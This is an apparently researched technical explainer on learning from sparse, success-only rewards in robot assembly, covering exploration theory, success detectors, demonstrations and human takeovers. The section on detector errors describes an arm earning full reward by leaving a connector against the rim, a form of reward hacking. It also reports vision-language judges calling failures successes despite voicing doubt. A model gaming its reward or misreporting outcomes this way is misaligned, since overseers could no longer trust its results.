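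If the tenth attempt inserts the connector at step 35, the returns are no longer all equal. Its return is −35, which raises the average to −84.5. The successful attempt then has a weight of +49.5, and each timeout has a weight of −5.5. But the update makes all 35 actions of the successful attempt more likely, including any that moved the connector away from the socket. The algorithm needs many successes to separate the useful actions from the ones that happened to accompany them.

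Algorithms that learn values can get stuck too. Q-learning, a standard example, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. In its simplest form, it updates the estimate after each action:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. If all estimates start at 0 and no reward arrives, they all stay at 0. The first success raises only the estimate for the final action. The next time the arm takes the action that leads to that final step, the estimate for that action rises too, and the value spreads back towards the start one step at a time. Algorithms that store and replay past attempts spread it faster, but only after they have stored a success.

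### Waiting for the first success

If a task has 20 two-way choices and only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences succeeds, an agent that chooses at random needs about a million attempts on average. At nine seconds per attempt, that takes 109 days. There is a 37% chance that it takes longer, and a 95% chance of at least one success requires 327 days. Each additional choice doubles these times.

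If each correct choice earned its own reward immediately, the agent could try both options for the first choice, keep the better one and move on to the next. It would need at most 40 attempts, which would take six minutes.

Most real tasks are easier than the 20-choice example because many action sequences succeed. The arm that Stranghöner and colleagues trained inserted the connector in 5% of attempts when it moved at random. At that rate, the first success takes 20 attempts on average, or three minutes. A task's length is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to explore. The share of action sequences that succeed matters much more.

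### Rare success, delay, noise and flat regions

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes two difficulties with infrequent rewards. The agent may take a very long time to find a reward, and then has trouble telling which of its actions earned it. The two difficulties come from different features of a task, and theory suggests that the first is usually worse.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) separates the two kinds of sparsity with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. An agent chooses a series of velocities, and most of its return depends on how close it finishes to a target. Shrinking the target makes success rarer (spatial sparsity), while dividing the movement into more steps puts more actions between the start and the reward (temporal sparsity).

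When the agent starts far from the target, the time it needs to learn grows roughly in proportion to

e^(d²/2) / d²

where d is the distance between the target and the agent's average finishing point at the start of training, measured in target sizes. Increasing this distance from three target sizes to six makes learning about 180,000 times slower. The learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent moves. With typical starting settings, it doesn't grow with the number of steps. Delay only added a later phase in which the agent, already able to hit the target, straightened its path. The target size in the formula includes the random variation in the agent's own movements, so more exploration makes a small target effectively larger.

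The model probably understates how much delay hurts learning. It tracks only the average update, but in practice a long delay also increases the random variation around that average, because each action's effect is mixed with the effects of all the others.

Noise slows learning even when successes are common. Suppose a small change to the policy raises the arm's success rate from 5% to 6%. An engineer would need about 8,100 attempts with each version, or 20 hours of running time per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard significance test. The same randomness obscures a learning algorithm's estimates of which actions helped, although the algorithm doesn't perform this test. In the office, a controller that runs during a mild week may look better than it is.

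The fourth cause, a flat region, can affect dense rewards as well as sparse ones. A reward based on vertical distance stays the same while the connector slides across the rim of the socket, even though the arm needs to learn to move sideways at that point. Similarly, an HVAC reward with a comfort band, a range of temperatures with no discomfort penalty, doesn't change as a room drifts towards the edge of the band.

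### Two rewards with the same shortest path

Both standard rewards for reaching a goal favour the shortest path. One gives +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with discounting, and the other gives −1 for every action. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that the choice between them can determine whether Q-learning finds the goal in a reasonable time. Their analysis covers the search until the goal is first reached, in deterministic environments.

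An agent starts in the leftmost square of a corridor, with the goal at the right-hand end. All its estimates start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest estimate, choosing at random between ties. It can only go right from the first square, so it moves to the second. Then it happens to go left, back to the start.

With the goal reward, both actions in the second square still have an estimate of 0. When the agent returns there, it has no record of having gone left, so it chooses at random again. With the action penalty, the estimate for the first move right fell to −1, and the estimate for the move left then fell to −1 + (−1) = −2. Going right from the second square still has an estimate of 0, so the agent goes right.

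The action penalty works because every true return is negative, which makes an initial estimate of 0 optimistic. An untried action therefore looks better than it is. Trying it lowers its estimate, so other untried actions look better by comparison. This leads the agent to explore systematically without a separate exploration rule.

Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, gives the exact bounds, where n is the number of states:

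| Reward | Initial estimates | Actions needed to reach the goal, in the hardest environments |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, discounted | 0 | At least exponential in n, on average |
| −1 per action | 0 | Proportional to n³ at most |
| +1 at the goal, discounted | 1 | Proportional to n³ at most |

The n³ bound cannot be improved for agents that start with no knowledge of the environment. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons constructed an environment in which any such agent may need n³/6 − n/6 actions, even if it draws a map as it explores. With 60 states, that is 35,990 actions.

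The exponential result does not apply to every environment. In a 60-state corridor, an agent that moves left or right at random needs only about 3,500 steps on average to get from one end to the other. If every wrong move instead sends it back to the start, it needs 59 correct moves in a row, which takes about 10¹⁸ steps on average. For the connector, a jam that ends the attempt is like being sent back to the start, while a sideways error that the arm can correct is like a single step backward.

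The third row of the table shows that the goal reward can also lead the agent to try new actions. With initial estimates of 1, trying an action that doesn't reach the goal lowers its estimate to γ, so untried actions look better. An action penalty can also fail to do this. With γ = 0.99 and initial estimates of −100, each update gives −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100, so the estimates don't change and the agent wanders at random until it reaches the goal. A designer choosing between the two rewards should therefore check the initial estimates too.

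These guarantees apply to agents that store a separate estimate for each state and action. When a neural network lowers its estimate for one action, it usually changes its estimates for similar actions too, which can remove its optimism about actions it has never tried. A pure policy-gradient method has no such estimates, so it still can't learn which actions are better from ten timeouts at −90.

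### Why some correct rewards are faster than others

Sowerby and colleagues tested how much learning speed varies among rewards with the same best policy. They generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid containing a goal and a patch of lava. Only 5,000 made the desired policy optimal. They ran Q-learning on each of these for 10,000 steps, and the number of steps on which it preferred the correct action varied considerably.

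They used two measures to explain the differences. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap is easier to detect when the value estimates contain errors. The subjective discount is the lowest discount factor from which the desired policy stays optimal all the way up to the task's own discount factor, γ. When it is low, the agent can find the right action without looking far ahead.

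In a 60-state corridor with γ = 0.95, the smallest action gap was about 0.0024 when the reward was +1 at the goal and 0.0485 when it was −1 per step. The step penalty also led to faster learning, as Koenig and Simmons's analysis predicts. For the connector, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of +1 for success, wasting one step when the socket is 35 steps away lowers the return by about 0.007. The agent has to detect this difference among returns that vary between 0 and nearly 1.

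Extra rewards did not always help. Sowerby and colleagues added subgoals every three states along the corridor and gave each a reward of −0.7, compared with −1 for ordinary states. The agent learned more slowly than it did with only a step penalty and a reward at the final goal. When the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal, it learned faster. A reward that varied at every state but had an action gap near zero performed much worse than a carefully designed one.

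Constructing the better rewards requires knowing the desired policy and how every action affects the environment. An engineer who knew both would have little need for reinforcement learning, so the results are more useful for explaining slow learning than for designing a connector reward.

### The effective horizon

The action gap describes the reward but says nothing about how the agent explores. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proposed a measure that includes both. They based it on a simple planning method:

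1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends. Repeat this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, then repeat the process from the next step.

With A possible actions and T steps per episode, the method takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. This equals T² × Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest value of H that gives the method at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy. The worst case is roughly T × Aᵀ steps, where T is the task's length and A is the number of available actions. A task is therefore much easier than its length suggests when H is much smaller than T.

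If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, H is close to T, and the agent has to try almost every sequence. If each correct action immediately earns a reward of 1, H is small and barely increases with T. H is just as small if those rewards all arrive at the end, because the random runs continue to the end and include them. This agrees with Vastola and Rajan's result that rare success impairs learning more than delayed reward does.

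Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on 155 environments from video games and grid puzzles, for which they computed the effect of every action in every state. In 104 of them, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it acted randomly afterwards. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual learning times was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula.

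The measure was less accurate at predicting how much extra rewards would speed up learning, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. It was better at predicting the benefit of starting from a policy already trained on human data or a similar task. In that case, the calculation replaces random actions with the starting policy, so the same environment and reward can have a different effective horizon.

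The tests covered only deterministic environments with a fixed set of actions. Calculating H requires a complete table of states and does not account for generalisation, an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. Engineers can't calculate H for a camera-guided robot arm, but they can count how often the arm reaches the goal by chance.

### Sparse rewards on robot arms

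Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, used this count to predict whether robots could learn from a penalty of −1 per step. They began with Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm that moves its fingertip to a random target on a flat surface. The target is larger in the easy version than in the hard one. They compared three rewards:

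- **Guiding:** the arm receives the negative of its distance to the target at each step, or +1 when it is inside the target. Episodes last 1,000 steps.
- **Contact:** the arm receives +1 for each step inside the target and 0 otherwise. Episodes last 1,000 steps.
- **Minimum-time:** the arm receives −1 per step until its fingertip is inside the target and almost still, which ends the episode.

In the minimum-time version, a timeout doesn't end the episode. The arm moves to a new starting position, the target stays where it was, and the penalties continue. The arm can also receive a penalty for the time the reset takes. For example, with a limit of 100 steps and a reset penalty of 20, three timeouts followed by a success after 25 more steps give a return of −385. The arm therefore can't escape the penalties by failing, as it could with the simplest connector reward.

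Vasan and colleagues trained 30 policies with each reward, using soft actor-critic (SAC) with the same settings. SAC learns both a policy and a value function. Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, slower with the contact reward, and slowest with the minimum-time reward, which also produced more varied results during training.

After training, however, policies trained on the minimum-time reward reached the target about three times faster than those trained on the guiding reward in the easy version, and twice as fast in the hard version. They also stayed inside the target longer. In the hard version, they even earned more of the guiding reward than the policies trained on it.

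This last result means that an incorrect reward cannot be the whole explanation. The policies trained on the guiding reward had not found the best way to maximise it. A possible reason is that fast and slow arrivals earn similar returns under that reward. An arm that arrives after 30 steps and stays there collects about 970 points, while one that arrives after 90 collects about 910 minus the distance penalties. With the minimum-time reward, the returns are −30 and −90.

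The three versions also differed in more than their rewards. Unlike the other two, the minimum-time version had episodes of varying length and required the arm to come almost to rest before an episode could end. Policies from the other two versions often failed to stop at the target, which probably explains part of the difference in how long the arm stayed there.

### Counting chance successes

Vasan and colleagues define the goal-hit rate as the number of times the untrained policy reaches the goal in a fixed number of steps. When they varied the time limit in simulation, the limits that produced more hits in 20,000 steps also led to better learning. A limit that is too short stops the arm before it reaches the goal, while one that is too long can leave it stuck somewhere uninformative.

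They concluded that ten hits in 20,000 steps are enough, based on how SAC uses its data. The algorithm stores the last 100,000 steps and trains on random batches of 256 steps. At that hit rate, the stored data contains about 50 successes, and roughly one batch in eight includes one. An algorithm that stores less data, or discards it after each update, might need a higher hit rate.

They then chose time limits for four real robots that learned from camera images. A robot succeeded when its target filled enough of the picture, such as 12% for the bean bag.

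| Task | Time limit | Average hits in 20,000 steps | Training steps | Time spent acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm moves its camera to a bean bag | 3, 6 or 30 s | 12.6, 13.0 or 7.8 | 60,000 | 0.7 hours |
| UR5 arm moves to a red shape on a screen | 6 s | 14.4 | 100,000 | 1.1 hours |
| Create mobile robot drives to a green note | 15 s | 18.8 | 100,000 | 1.25 hours |
| Vector mobile robot finds its charger | 30 s | 11 | 160,000 | 4.4 hours |

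The last column is training steps divided by the control rate, so it excludes resets and charging. All four robots learned their tasks from scratch in five runs each. On the two arms, the minimum-time policies reached the target only slightly faster than policies trained on a guiding reward, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

Every task passed the threshold with at least one time limit, so the robot results support the claim that ten hits are enough, but they don't show how few would be too few. In all four tasks, the robot has to reach a target, which it sometimes does by moving randomly. None of the tasks requires it to push parts together, where a wrong movement can jam them.

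Later studies support parts of this result. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. It learned more slowly with a sparse reward (−1 per step and +100 at the target) than with a dense one, but performed equally well by the end of training. These results, from five training runs, confirm that learning is slower with the sparse reward, but not that it leads to a better final policy.

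In *TimeRewarder*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) show that a well-designed dense reward can improve both learning speed and final success. They trained a model to estimate progress from videos of a task and used its estimates as the reward for ten simulated robot manipulation tasks. Agents trained with this reward achieved nearly perfect success on nine of the tasks within 200,000 steps per task. They did much better than agents with sparse rewards, and better than agents with dense rewards that people had written for the same tasks. These results are compatible with the claim by Vasan and colleagues, which depends on how often an untrained policy reaches the goal.

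In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) studied why time limits matter by interrupting agents during training and returning them to the start without erasing what they had learned. In a large grid, moderate resetting helped agents find the goal sooner. It also made each success more useful, because value spread back to the start faster along the shorter successful paths. Resetting at fixed intervals, which works like a time limit, helped most, but over a narrower range of settings than random resetting.

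Zhou and colleagues also trained DQN to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which they extended on one side so that the car could easily get lost. With a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, resetting at a moderate rate sped up learning. With −1 per step, it made little difference, and very frequent resets made performance slightly worse. This fits Koenig and Simmons's account, in which the penalty already pushes the agent towards untried actions. But Vasan and colleagues found that the time limit had a large effect with −1 per step. The two studies used different algorithms and tasks, and it isn't clear which explains the difference, so an engineer should measure the effect of a time limit on the actual robot.

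### When no number of trials is enough

If the count is zero, reaching the goal by chance may be impossible or just rare. For the connector, 20,000 steps are about 222 full attempts. If none succeeds, an engineer can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.3%, but cannot tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

This uncertainty limits what any algorithm can guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. They asked which goals have an algorithm that, in any environment, very probably finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps it can calculate in advance. That number may depend on the number of states and actions and on how reliable the result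 must be, but not on the unknown probabilities in the environment.

They proved that such an algorithm exists only for goals that can be judged as met or failed by a fixed deadline. This includes "insert the connector within 90 steps" but not "eventually insert the connector" or "never jam".

A factory version of their argument involves a stalled parts feeder with two buttons. Each press of one button restarts the feeder with probability p, and each press of the other breaks it with the same probability. Otherwise, nothing happens. The agent doesn't know which button is which, but it can reset the feeder during training. The goal is to restart the feeder eventually, so the best policy is to keep pressing the correct button until it works.

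Until something happens, the agent can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ whichever button is the right one, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For 90% reliability, this is 161 presses if p is 1%, but about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Whatever number of presses the engineer allows, some smaller value of p makes it insufficient. Yang and colleagues ran several existing algorithms on similar problems, and the number of steps they needed rose steeply as p fell.

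A deadline removes the problem. If the feeder must restart within 100 presses and p is one in a million, even the correct button almost never works in time, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Discounting has a similar effect, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value. An undiscounted reward of +1 for success with no time limit expresses the same goal as "eventually", so the negative result applies to it too.

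Engineers can also get a guarantee by supplying information about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier algorithms that use such information. Some require the smallest probability of any possible transition, and another requires the set of possible transitions. For the feeder, a manufacturer's statement that the correct button works at least once in 100 presses would be enough.

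The result concerns guarantees across all possible environments, so an algorithm may still succeed on a particular robot. The positive half of the theorem offers little practical help with camera images, because its bound on the number of steps grows with the number of states, and there are far more possible images than any robot could see.

### Checking whether the connector is learnable

Whether a controller can learn from a reward depends on the learning algorithm, the environment and the starting policy as well as the reward itself. In the connector task, if random motion succeeds in 5% of attempts, the arm should reach the goal about 11 times in 20,000 steps, just above Vasan and colleagues' threshold. But with the same success-only reward, one algorithm stayed at 5% success, while another reached 100% with the help of demonstrations and live corrections.

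The estimate of 11 is uncertain because the 5% success rate comes from a single success in 20 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 25%. Counting hits over the full 20,000 steps would take the arm about 33 minutes, plus resets, which is little time compared with what a failed training run would waste. The engineer can also repeat the count with different time limits before choosing one.

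If the count is too low, the engineer can keep the same reward and make the environment easier with a scripted approach that stops closer to the socket, or use demonstrations to get a better starting policy. The engineer can also add intermediate rewards, but then has to check that the best policy under the new reward still does the intended task.

The goal-hit rate is less useful for the office, because an untrained HVAC controller gets a reward every 15 minutes and will often keep the rooms comfortable by chance. Noise and delay make its reward hard to learn from. The weather affects every energy bill, and a building can take hours to respond to a change in its heating.

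## Success-only rewards on factory robots

Before an engineer can count or reward an arm's successes, something has to recognise them. For a connector, there are several options:

- A position threshold checks whether the gripper has reached a target position. It needs no extra hardware, but it measures the gripper, so it can't tell whether the part has slipped between the fingers.
- A force signature relies on the snap. Resistance rises as the latch bends and drops when it clicks into place. A part that slides off the rim of the socket can cause a similar drop.
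- An electrical test checks whether current flows through the pins. This comes closest to the connector's purpose, but the pins can touch before the latch closes, and the training rig needs extra wiring.
- A camera classifier is a neural network that labels each image as a success or a failure. It also works for parts without a latch or pins, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

A position threshold often needs extra conditions. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that seats a window in a wall opening with 2 mm of clearance on each side. An attempt succeeds when the window's centre is within 2 mm of its target, its tilt is below a limit and it is moving slower than 1 cm/s. The speed condition excludes a window that reaches the right position and bounces out again. The tilt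 limit is about 18 degrees, so the tight opening is mainly what has to keep the window straight. The simulator supplies these measurements without the error that every real sensor has.

For real arms, researchers often train a classifier to detect success. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure for their system, HIL-SERL, in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. An operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images. If it makes systematic mistakes, the operator records more examples of those cases.

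Stranghöner and colleagues trained the connector's success detector on 40 demonstrations. It takes the same input as the policy, including the wrist forces. A positive detection also returns control to the scripted motions, so a false positive both triggers the reward and sends the arm on to the next phase with the connector still loose.

The reward's definition of success may differ from the factory's. When Luo and colleagues trained an arm to insert a computer memory card, they counted an attempt as successful once the card was fully in the slot but not locked, because an unlocked card is easier to remove for the next attempt. A scripted push can lock it later, but an engineer who copies this approach has to check that the push works from every position the success detector accepts.

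### What detector errors do to learning

A classifier that is 97% accurate on single images can be useless as a reward. Suppose it wrongly reports success on 3% of images, independently, and an attempt ends at the first report of success. Over 90 steps, a failed attempt has a 94% chance of at least one false report. Requiring three reports in a row cuts this to about 0.2%. The improvement is smaller in practice, because consecutive images look alike and tend to produce the same mistake.

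Errors over whole attempts are easier to analyse. If the detector accepts a share f of failed attempts and misses a share m of successful ones, a policy with a true success rate of p earns an average reward per attempt of

f + p × (1 − f − m)

If the detector's errors are random and f + m is below 1, a better policy still earns more, but the errors shrink the differences between policies and add noise. The table shows the effect on an arm that succeeds in 5% of attempts, assuming equal error rates for successes and failures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

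| Balanced accuracy | Rewarded attempts that really succeeded | Attempts per version needed to detect an improvement from 5% to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 8,100 |
| 0.97 | 63% | 13,300 |
| 0.77 | 15% | 103,000 |
| 0.60 | 7% | 949,000 |

A detector therefore has to be most accurate at the start of training, when nearly every attempt is a failure that it could misclassify as a success. Once the arm succeeds in 90% of attempts, about 97% of the reported successes are real, even with the detector whose balanced accuracy is 0.77.

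Repeated errors in the success detector are worse than random ones. If the detector always counts a connector leaning against the rim at a certain angle as seated, the arm can earn the full reward by leaving it there. That position is probably easier to reach than the socket, so training will favour it. If repeated false negatives hide the arm's first few successes, the arm learns nothing from them and may keep pushing on a seated connector until time runs out.

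### Vision-language models as success detectors

A factory that assembles 50 products would need 50 classifiers. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, could replace them. Without any training on a task, it can use the instruction and a video of the attempt to judge whether the robot succeeded.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.77. On 124 recordings of contact-rich assembly, no detector exceeded 0.60 and the average was 0.52. The detectors did well when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on whether two parts had made contact, as it does in connector insertion.

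The errors also lean toward the more harmful kind, judging a failure to be a success. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning that one of the strongest models, Gemma-4-31B, wrote before its wrong answers. The reasoning often included a doubt, but the model answered "success" anyway. In one case, it counted a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and given it half a turn. Cropping the video to the area that decides the outcome helped a little, raising Gemini's mean score from 0.77 to 0.80 and its assembly score from 0.57 to 0.59.

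Fine-tuning models to spot robot failures didn't help either. All five fine-tuned detectors scored below the general models they were built on, two of them only slightly. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 81%, but about 80% of the recordings in that test were failures, and the model labelled almost everything a failure.

A good score on one benchmark may be a poor guide to a reward model's performance elsewhere. The 8-billion-parameter model from *RoboReward* (2026) rates an attempt's progress from 1 to 5. On its own benchmark, its average error of 0.67 points was the lowest of the models tested, but in the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues it scored 0.62 overall and 0.50 on assembly. In examples of errors from *RoboReward*, another model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave full marks to a robot that had left a drawer closed and two out of five to one that had opened it.

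*TOPReward* (2026) has better results. It calculates a score from the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, such as yes and no, rather than from the answer itself. On 279 recorded attempts, a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. But this figure measures ranking, so an engineer would still have to choose a cut-off. The figure also comes from a single benchmark, and the fine-tuned detectors had looked good on single benchmarks too.

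For a connector, a classifier trained on that part is still a safer choice than a vision-language model. The vision-language models in these tests were given only video, although some of the recordings included force or sound. An arm with a force sensor in its wrist already has a signal that these models did not use.

### Demonstrations and takeovers

With a reliable detector, the remaining difficulty is that success is rare. The engineer can address this by changing the data instead of the reward. In 2017, Vecerik and colleagues added human demonstrations to the replay buffer, the store of past steps from which the learner trains. In 2019, Schoettler and colleagues combined success-only rewards with conventional controllers or demonstrations to insert industrial connectors.

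HIL-SERL and SHaRe-RL, the system that Stranghöner and colleagues built for the connector, both draw half of every training batch from demonstrations. If there are 20 demonstrations of 45 steps, each ending in a success, a batch of 256 steps contains nearly three successes on average. Without demonstrations, at the goal-hit rate that Vasan and colleagues considered sufficient, only one batch in eight contains any. The demonstrations let value start spreading back from the socket before the arm has succeeded on its own.

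Demonstrations cover only the situations that the operator got into, and a half-trained arm gets into others. Takeovers add examples from those situations. The operator watches the arm practise, takes control with the 3D mouse when it gets stuck, and lets go once it has recovered. HIL-SERL adds the operator's steps to both the demonstrations and the practice data, and the policy's own steps to the practice data only. Takeovers don't change the reward, so a correction earns nothing unless the attempt ends in success.

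Luo and colleagues tested how much demonstrations and takeovers matter on three tasks, with 100 test attempts per task. With neither, the arm never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, it flipped an object in a pan every time, inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts, and never fitted a car dashboard panel. The full method, which started from about 20 demonstrations and added takeovers, reached 100% on all three tasks.

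HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on every task after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, except for fitting a timing belt, which took six hours. Policies trained by imitation alone, mostly with the same amount of human help, averaged 50% and took nearly twice as long per attempt. Luo and colleagues attribute HIL-SERL's faster attempts to discounting. The memory-card task used γ = 0.97, which makes finishing a second sooner worth as much as raising the success rate from 74% to 100%. Valuing speed this much did no harm here because the arm also became reliable.

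Takeovers work best when they are short. If the operator often steers the arm until the task is complete early in training, the learner overestimates the value of the states where those takeovers began, and training can become unstable. The method also depends on people. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tries to use human corrections more efficiently, but it still starts each of its five real-robot tasks with 20 successful demonstrations and needs an operator during training.

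### Scripted phases and the SHaRe-RL results

Scripts make chance success more likely by reducing what the arm has to get right. If random motion gets each direction of movement right a third of the time, independently, it gets all three right in one attempt in 27 when there are three directions, and all six right in one attempt in 729 when there are six. SHaRe-RL leaves only three directions to the policy. A script also returns the arm to a new random start, so nobody has to reset it between attempts.

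The controller also limits the force, which affects both the reward and the practice time. Each axis can push with up to 30 N in free space, but the limit shrinks as the measured contact force grows:

limit = 30 N × α(measured force)

Here α equals 1 at zero force and falls as the force rises, at a rate set so that the limit and the force settle at 5 N. In 20 collision tests with a commanded force of 20 N against a rigid stop, the measured force settled to within 1 N of 5 N in 0.3 seconds on average. With this limit, the reward no longer needs a large penalty for hard jams, and fewer attempts end early.

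Stranghöner and colleagues trained each version twice, for three hours each time, and tested it on 20 insertions without human help. The versions that used demonstrations started with 20. All the learned versions in the table used the success-only reward except the imitation policy, which used no reward, and the one labelled "distance reward".

| Version | Scripted phases | Demonstrations | Takeovers | Success | Average time |
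|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHaRe-RL | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 3.5 s |
| Imitation of the same human help | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% | 7.4 s |
| HIL-SERL | No | Yes | Yes | 65% | 7.4 s |
| SHaRe-RL without takeovers | Yes | Yes | No | 45% | 7.5 s |
| SHaRe-RL without either | Yes | No | No | 35% | 7.9 s |
| The same with PPO | Yes | No | No | 5% | 8.8 s |
| Distance reward with SAC | No | No | No | 5% | 8.7 s |
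| Human expert | – | – | – | 100% | 4.5 s |

With 20 test insertions, only large differences in success rate are meaningful. A method that succeeded all 20 times could still have a true success rate as low as 83%, and the gap between 45% and 35% is two insertions. The average times include failed attempts, which run for the full nine seconds. If all of HIL-SERL's failures were timeouts, its successful insertions took about 6.5 seconds, still much longer than SHaRe-RL's. The human expert steered the robot with the 3D mouse, so the expert's 4.5 seconds isn't the time a worker needs to plug in a connector by hand.

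The 35% result is the most informative about learnability. The scripted phases and the success-only reward were enough for the arm to learn something in three hours without demonstrations or corrections. PPO, which discards its data after each update, learned nothing under the same conditions. Successes were rare, at about 5%, so the ability to train on each one many times probably explains the difference.

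The distance reward was the negative of the vertical distance to the seated position:

r = −|z − z_goal|

This reward doesn't change while the part slides across the rim. Turning the connector doesn't change z either, so the reward gave the arm no information about which way to turn. During training, the arm stayed roughly above the opening and rarely entered the narrow region from which insertion is possible.

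The arm with the distance reward also lacked every other kind of help in the table, so this comparison does not show that a success-only reward beats a dense one. A fair test would use the distance reward in the full SHaRe-RL system, or give the success-only reward to the unaided arm. Luo and colleagues came close to the second test, and their arm scored 0% on all three tasks without human help. Neither reward seems to be enough on its own for tight assembly.

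### Action chunks

A policy that chooses a new action every tenth of a second has to make many good choices in a row before it receives a reward. To free a jammed window, for example, a robot may have to pull back, pivot and push again, and it receives no reward for any of these movements alone. With action chunks, the policy makes fewer decisions because each one selects a short sequence of actions. Jin and colleagues used one-second chunks of ten actions, which reduced the longest episodes from 600 decisions to 60.

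The value function then rates whole chunks. In the notation used earlier, with u for a chunk of ten actions, the simplest update is

Q(s, u) ← r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰ × max Q(s′, u′)

Each update carries value back ten steps instead of one. Chunks also make exploration more coherent, because a policy trained on demonstrations can propose a complete recovery movement instead of starting to pivot one way and changing direction at the next step.

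Jin and colleagues gave every learner 50 demonstrations, and some learners also practised for three hours in a real-time simulation. In the easier setting, the window started on a rack with position errors of up to 5 mm. In the harder one, it started in a random position on the ground. Each result comes from one training run and 100 test attempts.

| Version | Success from the rack | Success from the ground | Takeover time |
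|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, no takeovers | 0% | 0% | None |
| Single actions, with takeovers | 53% | 56% | 17 and 35 min |
| Chunks, no takeovers | 87% | 76% | None |
| Chunks, with takeovers | 100% | 100% | 12 and 15 min |
| Chunks, demonstrations only | 78% | 75% | None |
| HIL-SERL | 92% | 82% | 20 and 26 min |

Most of the jump from 0% to 87% may have little to do with learning from rewards. A policy that used chunks and only imitated the demonstrations already reached 78% from the rack and 75% from the ground. Three hours of practice without takeovers raised those rates by nine points and one point, respectively. Chunks seem to have made the demonstrations much more useful, which gave the arm frequent successes from the start. Jin and colleagues did not report an imitation-only version with single actions, so the two effects can't be separated.

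HIL-SERL also chooses one action at a time, and it reached success rates of 92% and 82% with takeovers, so whether chunks are needed depends on the rest of the algorithm. The best chunk length differed between the rack and the ground. Without takeovers, as chunks lengthened from 5 to 10 to 20 actions, success from the rack rose from 70% to 87% to 90%, but success from the ground fell from 82% to 76% to 73%. A longer chunk gives the arm fewer chances to adjust to new observations.

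All of the experiments ran in simulation, with a perfect success detector and no risk of breaking a window. Each version had only one run, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 0% and 87% is too large to be chance.

### Easier starts and relabelled goals

Starting the agent near the goal is one of the oldest ways to make success more frequent. The earlier task with 20 two-way choices needed about a million random attempts. If the engineer starts the agent five choices from the end, one attempt in 32 succeeds by chance. Once the agent has learned those five, the engineer moves the start back another five. If one success is enough to learn each stage, the four stages take about 128 attempts in total, or 19 minutes at nine seconds each.

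For the connector, this means starting with the part aligned just above the socket and gradually increasing the starting error. Someone has to place the part there or write a script to do it. The final stage of training must also use the starting positions that the arm will meet in production. Stranghöner and colleagues ran the whole sequence of scripted motions in every training attempt so that the learned phase always started from errors the earlier phases had produced.

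Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, gets successes out of failed attempts. The policy receives the goal as part of its input. If the arm was supposed to put a part at position g but left it at g′, the learner stores the attempt twice, once as a failure to reach g and once as a success at reaching g′:

(s, a, r for goal g, s′) and (s, a, r for goal g′, s′)

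The second copy is useful because the same movements would have succeeded if g′ had been the goal. After enough attempts with different outcomes, the policy learns how to reach many positions, perhaps including the one the engineer wants. The reward rule stays the same, and only the goal in the stored data changes.

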